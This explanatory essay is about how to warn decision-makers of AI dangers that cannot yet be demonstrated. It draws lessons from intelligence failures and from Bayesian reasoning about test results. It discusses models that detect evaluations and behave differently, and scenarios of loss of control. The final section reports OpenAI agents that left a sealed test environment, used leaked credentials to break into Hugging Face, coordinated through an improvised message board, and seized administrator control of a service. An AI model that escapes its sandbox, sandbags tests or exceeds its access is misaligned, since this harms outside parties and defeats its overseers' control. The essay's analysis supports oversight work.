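# How to warn decision-makers about AI dangers that cannot yet be demonstrated

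## What does it mean to warn of a danger that cannot yet be demonstrated?

A warning is a judgement that harm may be coming, given to someone who can act in time to reduce it. The United States has employed specialists in warning since the early Cold War, when it set up offices to watch for a surprise attack by the Soviet Union. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the testers who examine their models, now face a similar task. They sometimes have reason to think that a model could help someone make a weapon, or could escape its developers' control, before they can demonstrate it. They must then decide what to say, to whom and how firmly. The decision-maker who hears the warning (an executive, a board, a minister or a senior official) has to choose what to do without proof.

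### Warnings, forecasts and incident reports

Much of the thinking about warning comes from Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. Grabo was a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialised from 1949 in strategic warning, meaning early notice that a hostile state will probably attack. She describes a warning as a piece of reasoning that people can neither confirm nor refute "until it is too late". In the last week of August 1939, nearly everyone expected war in Europe, but nobody could have proved it was about to break out, because it depended on what people would decide to do. When officials demand proof in such a case, analysts can offer only a probability.

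Grabo also held that a warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker, who "must know that he has been warned". By this standard, an analyst who tells only colleagues has not warned anyone, and neither has an agency that buries an ominous phrase in a long factual text and cites it afterwards to show how well it did. She also judged warnings by whether action followed. In November 1950 an interagency committee in Washington concluded that China would probably intervene in the Korean War on a large scale. The Chinese offensive came about ten days later, and in the meantime nobody had ordered American and allied troops to stop advancing towards the Chinese border. Grabo accepted that the committee had issued a warning but still counted the episode as a failure. This is a strict standard because it makes the person who warns partly answerable for what the listener does.

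More recently, Proctor's *(Re)defining Warning* (2023) reviewed the main American documents on the subject and proposed a modern definition. It defines a warning as an explicit communication about a possible change for the worse, aimed at a person or office with the authority to respond, and meant to persuade them that the threat is real and prompt an informed decision. Persuasion is a large addition, because most intelligence work aims only to inform. Anyone who suspects AI companies or campaigners of exaggerating dangers will dislike it, with some reason, because a person whose job is to persuade has a motive to slant the evidence. But the definition also calls for an informed decision, which nobody can make from a slanted account. Even without salesmanship, a judgement can count as a warning, provided the listener understands it and can still act.

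A forecast gives the chance of some event and, unlike a warning, need not have an audience. Someone who puts even odds on a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2028 has made a forecast. It becomes a warning when they take it to the head of an electricity company who has time to prepare. A warning doesn't have to name a date. In the autumn of 1969, American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos, and for eight weeks in a row they predicted a major offensive. They then dropped the prediction because readers had begun to question it, and took it up again in January. The offensive came in mid-February. Grabo concluded from cases like this that analysts can often tell whether an adversary is preparing to attack, but seldom when the attack will come.

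How early a warning must come depends on how long the response takes. Proctor quotes John Bird, formerly the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, as saying, "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Proctor notes that decisions about new technologies may involve research and budgets, and so need years of notice.

An incident report, unlike a warning, describes harm that has already happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that separates AI incidents from AI hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is labelled a "hazard" because an AI model had found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms but nobody had broken into anything. A hazard entry is closer to a warning than an incident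 report is, but it stays in a database until somebody shows it to a person who can act on it.

### Three kinds of statement

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave analysts a simple way to sort their statements. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he imagined an officer making three statements in a report on photographs from a reconnaissance flight over a country called "the Blanks".

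1. There is a new airfield at this spot, and its longest runway is 10,000 feet. The camera recorded it, so this is as near to plain fact as intelligence gets.
2. It is almost certainly a military airfield. The Blanks know whether this is true and the officer does not. All the aircraft on the field are military and the buildings resemble those at known bases, which takes the case, Kent thought, about 90 percent of the way.
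3. The Blanks could lengthen the runways and make the field part of their network of strategic bases, and they probably will. This may be something "no man alive can know", because the Blanks may not have made up their minds.

Kent also proposed fixed odds for words such as "probably", but the sorting is useful without them. Suppose a tester reports that a model completed 30 of 40 hacking exercises, which is a fact. The tester adds that the model could probably break into a real company's network, which is an estimate of something that a good enough experiment could determine. The tester then says that criminals will be using such models against hospitals within a year, which depends on choices the criminals have yet to make. If all three statements appear in one paragraph, a hurried reader may think the prediction about hospitals is as certain as the test score.

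The comparison with AI is imperfect. Kent's officer didn't know the answer because another government kept it secret, whereas with an AI model, often nobody knows the answer, including the developer. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Governments initiated this assessment after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

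### Four reasons why nobody can demonstrate the danger

Sometimes a warning is about a capability that does not exist yet but that the trend points towards. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations signed an open letter about cyber defence, which predicted that AI models would carry out a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks in the following months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). No test of the models available that August could have proved this, since the prediction was partly about models that companies were still building. Decision-makers can, however, check how steadily abilities have grown and how accurate earlier extrapolations were. Even a steady trend can change, and Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent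 rate, or accelerate dramatically.

In other cases the capability may already exist, but tests cannot establish whether it does. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Nobody will run the direct experiment of letting novices try, so testers use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory work. A high score on these doesn't show whether a beginner could obtain and handle the materials. A low score is also inconclusive, because a determined user may get more out of a model than the testers did (the elicitation gap), and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness). In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities,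 but acknowledges among the report's limitations that those capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more prevalent, than it believes.

A third reason is secrecy. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods. Anthropic had disclosed more in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, neither of which endangered any system in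 use. People who have seen the evidence for the December finding can treat it as fact, but a bank's head of security, who has not seen it, must take on trust both that the weaknesses are real and that they pose no immediate threat to the public.

Finally, some dangers could be fully demonstrated only by the harm itself. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Researchers can demonstrate parts of this scenario in a laboratory, but if they show a model escaping from a sealed test environment and then shut it down, a sceptic can fairly answer that they were still able to stop it. Demonstrating a danger is easier in cryptography,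 where a researcher can break a test key without hurting anyone. Those who worry about inflated dangers also have a good point, because a claim that no safe experiment could confirm is also hard to refute, and its supporters can keep making it for decades.

Real warnings tend to mix these reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. A minister who read that would want to know how much of the fear came from test results, how much from evidence the staff could not share and how much from extrapolation. Better tests would help if the results were inconclusive, but if the evidence were secret, the minister would instead need a trusted person who had seen it.

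### Who warns whom, and with what

The basic tool is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help with a cyberattack. Companies connect these tests to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards. A company might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create a chemical or biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated plans of this general kind in 2025.

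Somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, because the companies typically avoid explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The thresholds were designed to trigger stronger safeguards when testing showed that a model had crossed them. In 2025 several developers turned on those safeguards without such a result, because they could not rule out that further testing would produce one.

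Companies usually report the results in a system card, which is published with the model and describes the tests and the company's judgement of the model's risks. A system card is not addressed to anyone in particular. By Grabo's standard, it does not count as a warning until someone with the power to act has read it and understood what it implies.

Warnings usually travel upwards. A tester, who may work for the company, an outside evaluator or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, warns the executives who can delay a release. The executives may warn a government, which can alert or compel people whom the company cannot reach. The cryptography finding was passed up in this way. Researchers found the weaknesses, their companies informed the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards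 that rest on different mathematics. The owners of computer networks had this warning three days before they learned that it originated with AI companies.

### The evidence dilemma

Decision-makers face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls the "evidence dilemma". Because AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, they must often weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the harm. One unexpected advance came between the first edition's completion on 5 December 2024 and its publication in January. OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently,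 and Bengio had to add a note at the front of the report. The same edition offered early warning systems as a partial answer, some of which would trigger predetermined measures when new evidence of risk emerged.

The 2026 edition describes the same dilemma but presents both sides of it as worse. Bengio and colleagues now say that early interventions may be harmful as well as ineffective, and that bad ones may become entrenched. The evidence that would justify waiting has also become harder to collect. They report that testing before release is less reliable than it was, because it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

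Past intelligence work gives reason to doubt that a threat will become clearer with time. Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, described a widely held belief that evidence grows and improves as an attack approaches. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, American intelligence reported clearly that the Soviet Union was able to invade but put off judging whether it would, apparently because it expected firmer signs. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, similarly argues from Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 that expecting an unmistakable warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

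This carries over to AI only in part. Nobody can rerun an invasion, but testers can examine a model repeatedly, and for some risks waiting has produced evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, while the case for risks from future capabilities still relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. According to a CIA paper on strategic warning, a senior official remarked that most potentially devastating threats start out looking unlikely. That doesn't mean most unlikely-looking threats are real, and the paper says analysts should help officials decide which ones deserve serious attention.

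People who warn about AI can borrow a good deal from this tradition, starting with the rule that a warning must reach someone and the habit of keeping facts apart from estimates. But an analyst counting Soviet divisions had not raised them and earned nothing from them, while an AI company often creates and sells the thing it warns about, and studies it more closely than anyone else can. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, point out that Anthropic, which has warned of existential threats from AI, raised more than $81 billion in a share offering on 19 November 2026. (Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, had led a public statement against the company's risk-taking the day before.) Listeners therefore have grounds for suspicion that Grabo's readers did not have. Unlike an intelligence service watching a foreign army, the company can also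 stop building the thing it warns about.

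## Why do warnings fail when the information was there?

After a surprise attack, investigators usually discover that somebody had seen signs of it. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws a paradox from the work of the political scientist Richard Betts, which is that accurate signals are always in the system before a significant failure, yet failures are inevitable. If so, collecting more information will not be enough, because the problem is how people use what they already have. Scholars disagree about who makes the mistakes and whether they could do better.

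### Why reforms disappoint

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent major failures. In his account, analysts have usually found the relevant facts, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He put most of the blame on the psychology of leaders. He later put this more bluntly, in a line quoted in the CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*: "cognition cannot be altered by legislation."

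Betts reviewed the usual remedies and judged each either impractical or likely to create a new problem. One remedy is to have several officials argue rival views in front of the leader. But a leader who isn't an expert has trouble judging between experts who disagree, so the debate can strengthen a wrong argument as easily as a right one. Leaders are also short of time. Even during a brief stint as a junior member of the US National Security Council staff, Betts never had time to read all the intelligence analysis relevant to his work.

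Israel's experience gives some support to Betts's claim that intelligence failures are inevitable. After the 1973 war surprised the Israeli government, reformers proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. Betts pointed out that the United States had already tried an equivalent of each, and American agencies had failed to foresee the same war. Reforms could still make failures rarer without eliminating them, but that would be hard to measure.

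### Beliefs that absorb contrary evidence

*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) examines why the CIA was slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall, as he did in 1979, and why the United States misjudged Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Jervis found that in both cases people's expectations and needs strongly influenced what they saw in the evidence.

American analysts expected the Shah to respond forcefully to revolutionary protesters. When he did not, they took it as a sign that the protesters weren't very powerful, according to Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*. A crackdown would presumably have reassured them too, by showing that he was in control. People who can fit either outcome to their belief won't change their minds when they learn which one happened.

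People have good reason to trust their expectations, which are usually right. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year "the worriers and fretters" came to him with predictions of war, and he denied them. He was wrong only twice. Someone who relies on the base rate (how often something is true in comparable cases) in this way will be right in almost every year but will fail to predict either world war.

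Jervis doubts that better analysis would have reversed the judgements on Iran and Iraq. He thinks it would mainly have made the analysts less certain. He wants analysts to state their assumptions and ask what evidence they should see if they are right, but he doesn't promise that careful reasoning will lead to the right answer.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The official inquiry after the war, under the judge Shimon Agranat, called this theory "the concept". It was a sensible reading of Egyptian policy until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without the aircraft. He planned only to cross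 the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far side, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect his troops.

In September and early October 1973, Egypt massed forces along the Suez Canal and Syria did the same below the Golan Heights. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. On 4 October the Soviet Union began to evacuate the families of its advisers from both countries. Israeli military intelligence attributed most of this to an Egyptian exercise and Syrian fear of an Israeli strike. The evacuation was harder to explain, but on 5 October the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, still thought war unlikely. That night a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon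 on 6 October, when Israel had barely begun to call up its reserves.

Betts attributes the 1973 failure largely to people who disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted "finished intelligence", the analysts' considered assessment. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, by contrast, American decision-makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected the analysis. Always trusting raw reports over analysis would therefore have helped leaders in 1973 but hurt them in 1974.

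An earlier false alarm made matters worse. In May 1973 Israeli commanders had rated an attack more likely than they did in October, and none came. Betts writes that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility over this and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. They had reason to trust the intelligence officers, who had shown better judgement in the most recent test.

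The case fits Jervis's explanation better than Betts's because the official estimate itself was wrong, so Israel's leaders did not overrule a correct one. The analysts had a reasonable theory behind the estimate, and the leaders trusted them.

### Specific warnings and receptive readers

Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, is more hopeful, partly because he studied successes as well as failures. According to a reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, his thesis is that surprise attacks fail when intelligence agencies give precise tactical warning and decision-makers are receptive to it. Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway, six months later. Before Midway, US Navy codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to have three aircraft carriers waiting.

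Dahl thinks the main difficulty with conventional attacks is getting commanders to accept what intelligence officers tell them. With terrorist attacks, such as those of 11 September 2001, he gives as much weight to the lack of specific intelligence. Jamie Sculerati, a retired US Air Force colonel who also reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, suggests that the difference also arises because recipients' jobs affect how specific they need a warning to be. In Sculerati's account, military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas the police officers who receive warnings of terrorism are trying to build a court case and often set ambiguous reports aside.

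Dahl's second condition, receptiveness, risks being circular. If historians call Nimitz receptive because he acted, his receptiveness can't explain why he acted, so they need signs of it from before the decision. Copple, who warns against waiting for unmistakable evidence, would point out that requiring specificity also has a drawback, since it gives readers an excuse to ignore imprecise warnings.

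### The Yugoslavia estimate of 1990

In October 1990, US intelligence agencies gave an early, plain and mostly correct warning that Yugoslavia was likely to break up. It came in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' agreed judgement, which Marten van Heuven, the national intelligence officer for Europe, had commissioned that spring. The first draft concluded that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through" because collapse was too dark a prospect for them to allow. Van Heuven, who had visited Belgrade in the meantime, found this unpersuasive and gave the job to another drafter. In the final version, the agencies predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federation within a year and would probably dissolve within two, and none of them dissented. Treverton and Miles (2015), in *Unheeded Warning of War*, call the estimate "stunningly prescient" but find that it had no apparent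 impact on policy.

The federation had ceased to exist by January 1992. But the drafters had expected the early fighting to be in Kosovo, where it did not break out, and had paid too little attention to Bosnia. They foresaw bitter and intractable violence between communities but called a full-scale war between the republics "unlikely", as the extract in the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* shows. A reader in 1990 could have expected the violence to be nasty but contained.

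Treverton and Miles asked officials why they had set the estimate aside. Many had been too busy. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August and the Soviet Union was weakening, so a crisis still a year off could wait. James Dobbins, then the State Department's acting assistant secretary for Europe, said they would have looked at the estimate and agreed it was a problem for later. Dennis Ross, the department's head of policy planning, recalled that it was very hard to interest the secretary of state, James Baker, in Yugoslavia at all.

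Some of the most senior readers also knew the country well, which may have made them harder to persuade. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had been an air attaché in Belgrade, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, had been ambassador there. They had seen Yugoslavia survive for decades, and American policy favored its unity. The research in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* suggests that experts make the same mistakes as everyone else, and that the confidence that comes with expertise can make the effects worse. Not everyone involved accepts this explanation. David Gompert, who handled Europe at the National Security Council, denied that policymakers had listened selectively. Robert Gates, later director of central intelligence, thought that he, Scowcroft and Eagleburger had held back because they knew the region's history and saw almost no chance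 of fixing the conflict.

Treverton and Miles also blame habits of thought left over from the Cold War. American leaders had long called for "self-determination" in Eastern Europe, meaning freedom from Moscow. In Yugoslavia, the same principle supported the republics that wanted to secede.

The officials also complained that they had nothing to act on. The drafters had written that the United States could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity and had offered no options. Gompert said he already knew the bad news and needed "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible." Dobbins wanted to know where outsiders could apply pressure, and said that without this "you might as well send it straight to the outbox." Van Heuven thought the criticism unfair. He believed that the drafters' job was not to judge policy and that the agencies would probably not have agreed on a text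 that included options.

Many of these explanations come from interviews conducted more than twenty years later with people who had reputations to protect. Several officials recalled that the estimate had contained nothing new. That was true by late 1991, but when the estimate came out, it alarmed the American ambassador in Belgrade, Warren Zimmermann, who feared it would become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some leaders may also have understood the warning and chosen not to act. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, said in 2000 that Yugoslavia had not been vital enough to justify military intervention, and that he still thought so. Cheney would count as unreceptive in Dahl's framework, but that label covers both readers who disbelieve a warning and those who believe it but have other priorities.

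### Warning as persuasion

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which may contain claims about knowledge (what is coming), relevance (why it matters to the recipient) and action (what the recipient could do). The recipient has to notice the warning, believe it, give it priority over other business and act on it, and the warning can fail at any of these steps. The Yugoslavia estimate contained a strong knowledge claim but no assessment of American interests, and its only claim about action was that little would work. Several senior readers noticed the warning and believed it but never gave it priority.

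The book *Warning about War*, by Meyer and colleagues, compares the United States, Britain and Germany with the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It examines four cases in depth: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Unusually, it covers warnings from journalists and campaigners as well as from analysts, diplomats and senior officials.

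*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) reports that the most effective warners tended to know the decision-makers personally and have a good track record. They understood what the decision-makers cared about, shared their broad political outlook and were willing to take some professional risks. Many of the warnings studied were vague or hedged, and Meyer advises warners to be more precise about the likelihood, timing and scale of the harm, and to include something the reader can do today. One of the most successful warnings described the suffering a conflict would cause, but also how evangelical Christians at home would react to it and how it might hurt the leader's electoral chances.

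The factors on this list don't make a warning true, and a well-connected official whose politics suit decision-makers would also find it easier to spread a false alarm. That should worry anyone who thinks AI dangers are being exaggerated. Four conflicts are too few to separate the effect of personal trust from that of a good track record, since the two often go together.

The model also changes what counts as success. In an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), De Franco argues that people should judge a warning by its own goal, which may be only to change how probable someone thinks an atrocity is. By this standard, a warning can succeed even if a minister understands it, weighs the drawbacks of acting and reasonably does nothing. Grabo's stricter standard counts any warning without a response as a failure.

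### Senders, readers and the gap between them

Some warnings fail because experts give them too weakly or too late. According to a Reuters investigation that Meyer cites, British scientists did not put their fears forcefully to the government early in the COVID-19 pandemic and could have spelled out the probable deaths sooner. Meyer says many experts are satisfied to be "heard and understood" and do not press for action.

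Readers can also resist a clear message, even when it isn't bad news. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism even if South Vietnam did. Johnson did not welcome this, because his policy in Vietnam assumed the opposite.

Other failures come from the relationship between the two, as with Elazar's lost credibility, or from an organisation that makes nobody responsible for the next step. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, argues that in governments and large companies no single office has the authority to turn warnings into preventive action. The officer adds that the incentives are lopsided, because an official who acts on a mistaken warning faces visible consequences, while many people share the blame for ignoring a correct one.

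The officer's main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American agencies forecast it correctly and in public, but governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent most of the lethal aid only after the invasion had begun. The officer, who then led an intelligence team at a large company, gave its managers a similar forecast, and they moved staff out before the attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, since evacuating an office is much easier than deterring Russia.

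### Do the warnings look clear only in hindsight?

Scholars chose most of these cases because something had gone wrong. Jervis calls this "searching on the dependent variable", picking cases by their outcome and then looking for causes. Finding vague warnings before ten disasters proves little until someone checks how many equally vague warnings came before successes. *Early Warning Revisited*, a paper from the Israeli military, likewise says that research on strategic surprise is based mainly on failures. Jervis adds that nobody can say how often intelligence fails, because the number of failures and the number of attempts are both hard to establish.

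Hindsight makes old evidence look clearer than it was. Rwanda is the standard example of a genocide that the world ignored despite plenty of warning. In their chapter *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), Meyer and colleagues checked the sources that other writers cite and found that most contained worrying signs but no actual warning. This doesn't clear the governments involved, but it makes ill will and indifference a less complete explanation.

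Successful warnings are hard to see because, as Grabo put it in *Warning Intelligence*, "a non-event attracts no attention." They can even look like false alarms. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if an attacker calls off an attack because he has lost surprise, the analysts who predicted it will appear to have been wrong. The historical record therefore probably undercounts successes and overcounts false alarms.

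In two successes that scholars have studied, the recipients had a practical way to respond and some reason to believe the warning. Nimitz had carriers that he could move. In Macedonia in 2001, Meyer says, preventive action against ethnic conflict benefited from fresh lessons from the war in neighbouring Kosovo. But these cases are a selection. The most useful comparison would be a large set of confident, well-argued warnings about dangers that never materialised, and that is still missing. Without it, nobody can say how often a busy official is right to set a warning aside.

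### What carries over to AI

Most of these mechanisms depend on how people and offices work, so they plausibly apply to AI companies and the governments that deal with them. An executive who has released several models without disaster is much like the Foreign Office researcher. Each uneventful release is real evidence that the next will be uneventful, but relying on that evidence will fail on the one occasion that matters most. A researcher who is convinced that a model is dangerous can make the opposite mistake, treating a bad test result as proof and a good one as a sign that the model recognised the test. Jervis advises saying before a test what result would count against one's view, which helps guard against both mistakes.

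False alarms are probably a problem here as well. If a safety team persuades its company to delay a release and no danger appears, the team may end up where Elazar was in October. The demand for options should also carry over, but a company can restrict, retrain or withhold its own model, whereas the United States could do little about Yugoslavia. Company executives therefore have less excuse for feeling helpless. A minister worried about another country's model is closer to Gompert's position.

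Of the reasons warnings fail, deception by an enemy applies least to AI. Sadat disguised his preparations for war as a military exercise, and he could have changed his plans if Israel had mobilised early. Many AI dangers involve no such planner, though there are partial exceptions. Criminals who misuse models will try to hide it, and evaluation awareness (a model detecting that it is being tested) can mislead the model's examiners, whether or not it involves anything like a plan.

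Base rates are also much weaker for AI. The Foreign Office researcher could draw on decades of war scares that had not led to war, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems escaping human control. A reader who dismisses such a warning because these things never happen is relying on a very short history, and so is a warner who claims to know how likely an escape is.

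## How does a true signal get lost in noise?

The idea that a warning can get lost among other information comes mainly from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she asked why Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 surprised a government that could read Japan's secret codes. According to History News Network, she worked largely from the 39 volumes of hearings that Congress held after the war. She found that officials had signals, meaning information that pointed to what was about to happen, but also a great deal of noise, meaning reports and assessments that pointed to something else.

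Much of the noise was plausible. Some intelligence suggested that Japan would attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's article *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Japan did attack the Philippines, so a report that drew attention away from Hawaii could be correct. Earlier false alarms had made officials less watchful. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

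On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching. An officer told them not to worry, because American bombers were due from California. The planes were Japanese, but the American bombers would also have shown up on the radar. A signal is useful only to the extent that it appears more often when the danger is real than when it isn't.

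### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 2% of new AI models have a dangerous ability (the base rate), and testers run a test for it on 10,000 models. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones.

1. 200 of the models are dangerous and 9,800 are harmless.
2. The test flags 160 of the dangerous models (80% of 200).
3. It also flags 980 of the harmless ones (10% of 9,800).
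4. Of the 1,140 flagged models, 160 are dangerous, and 160 ÷ 1,140 is about 14%.

The 80% is the chance that a dangerous model sets off the test. It is easily confused with what the tester wants to know, which is the chance that a model that sets off the test is dangerous. This second chance is low because harmless models are so much more common.

Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly. A positive result is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by eight. The odds start at 1 to 49 and become 8 to 49, which is a probability of 14%.

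The answer depends heavily on the base rate. With a base rate of 10%, one positive result would mean a 47% chance of danger, and with a base rate of 0.1% it would mean less than 1%. Because base rates for AI dangers are so uncertain, a worried researcher and a sceptical executive can reason correctly about the same test result and still disagree.

### Three alarms, or one alarm three times

Suppose the testers run two more tests with the same error rates, and that the errors are independent, so a false alarm on one test doesn't make a false alarm on another more likely. The second test flags 128 of the 160 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so a model flagged by both tests has a 57% chance of being dangerous. The third test flags about 102 of the remaining dangerous models and 10 of the remaining harmless ones, so a model flagged by all three has a 91% chance of being dangerous.

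That figure falls sharply if the tests share a flaw. For example, all three might use the same questions, and the answers might have leaked onto the internet. A harmless model that had memorised them would then look skilled every time. In the extreme case, the second and third tests only repeat the first result, so the count stays at 160 dangerous models and 980 harmless ones, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous stays at 14%.

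Even a small overlap in false alarms makes three alarms much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose each test still has a false alarm rate of 10%, but 1% of the harmless models have memorised the answers and set off all three. About 105 harmless models then set off all three instead of 10, and the chance that a model with three alarms is dangerous falls from 91% to about 49%. Before treating alarms as separate evidence, a decision-maker should ask what single mistake could have caused all of them.

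Second-hand reports can make one piece of evidence look like several. A minister might see a newspaper story, a think-tank briefing and an adviser's note about a dangerous model, all of which go back to one test at one company. Blum and Paté-Cornell allow for this in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies probabilistic updating to Pearl Harbor. Their analyst has to judge whether signals are independent or correlated, and whether to warn now or wait for more of them.

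### Why weak evidence needs pooling

Independent clues that are weak individually can add up to a serious warning. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being real, and a clue is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't. That clue raises the chance to about 4%, which a busy person could reasonably ignore. Five such clues, if they are independent, raise it to about 40%. But if five teams hold one clue each, all five may do nothing even though each has judged its own evidence correctly.

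Anyone who pools the evidence also needs the results of the tests that raised no alarm. A harmless model given 30 of these tests will set off about three alarms by chance. Someone who hears only about those three would calculate a 91% chance that the model is dangerous, even though a dangerous model would have set off about 24. People who suspect that AI dangers are being inflated have a practical reason to worry about this, because alarming results are passed on more readily than dull ones.

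### Why a clean test reassures less than it seems

A clean result in the same example is much less informative than it sounds. The test misses 40 of the 200 dangerous models and correctly clears 8,820 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Of the 8,860 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, or about 0.5%. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.5%, but the model was already 98% likely to be harmless before the test.

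Evaluation awareness weakens the result further. Suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave harmlessly, which cuts detection from 80% to 40%. Of the 8,940 models that pass, 120 are now dangerous, or about 1.3%, so passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only slightly.

Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Without evaluation awareness, three independent clean results would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.02%. But a model that recognises one test may recognise the next two. If the 100 aware models pass every time, three clean results leave the chance at about 1.4%. Testers would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as watching the model in ordinary use, than from a fourth test of the same kind.

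### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The models were working as agents, meaning they used software tools to pursue long tasks by themselves. Agents that were stuck on very hard tasks, some perhaps impossible, found a way onto the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They got in with the help of login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online.

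OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several signs that came before the break-in and others that came before anyone understood it.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board to contact other agents, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Leaders handling the July incident were still unaware of the message board |
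| 27 June | Something was scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | They traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had failed, and someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI's incident responders | They rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
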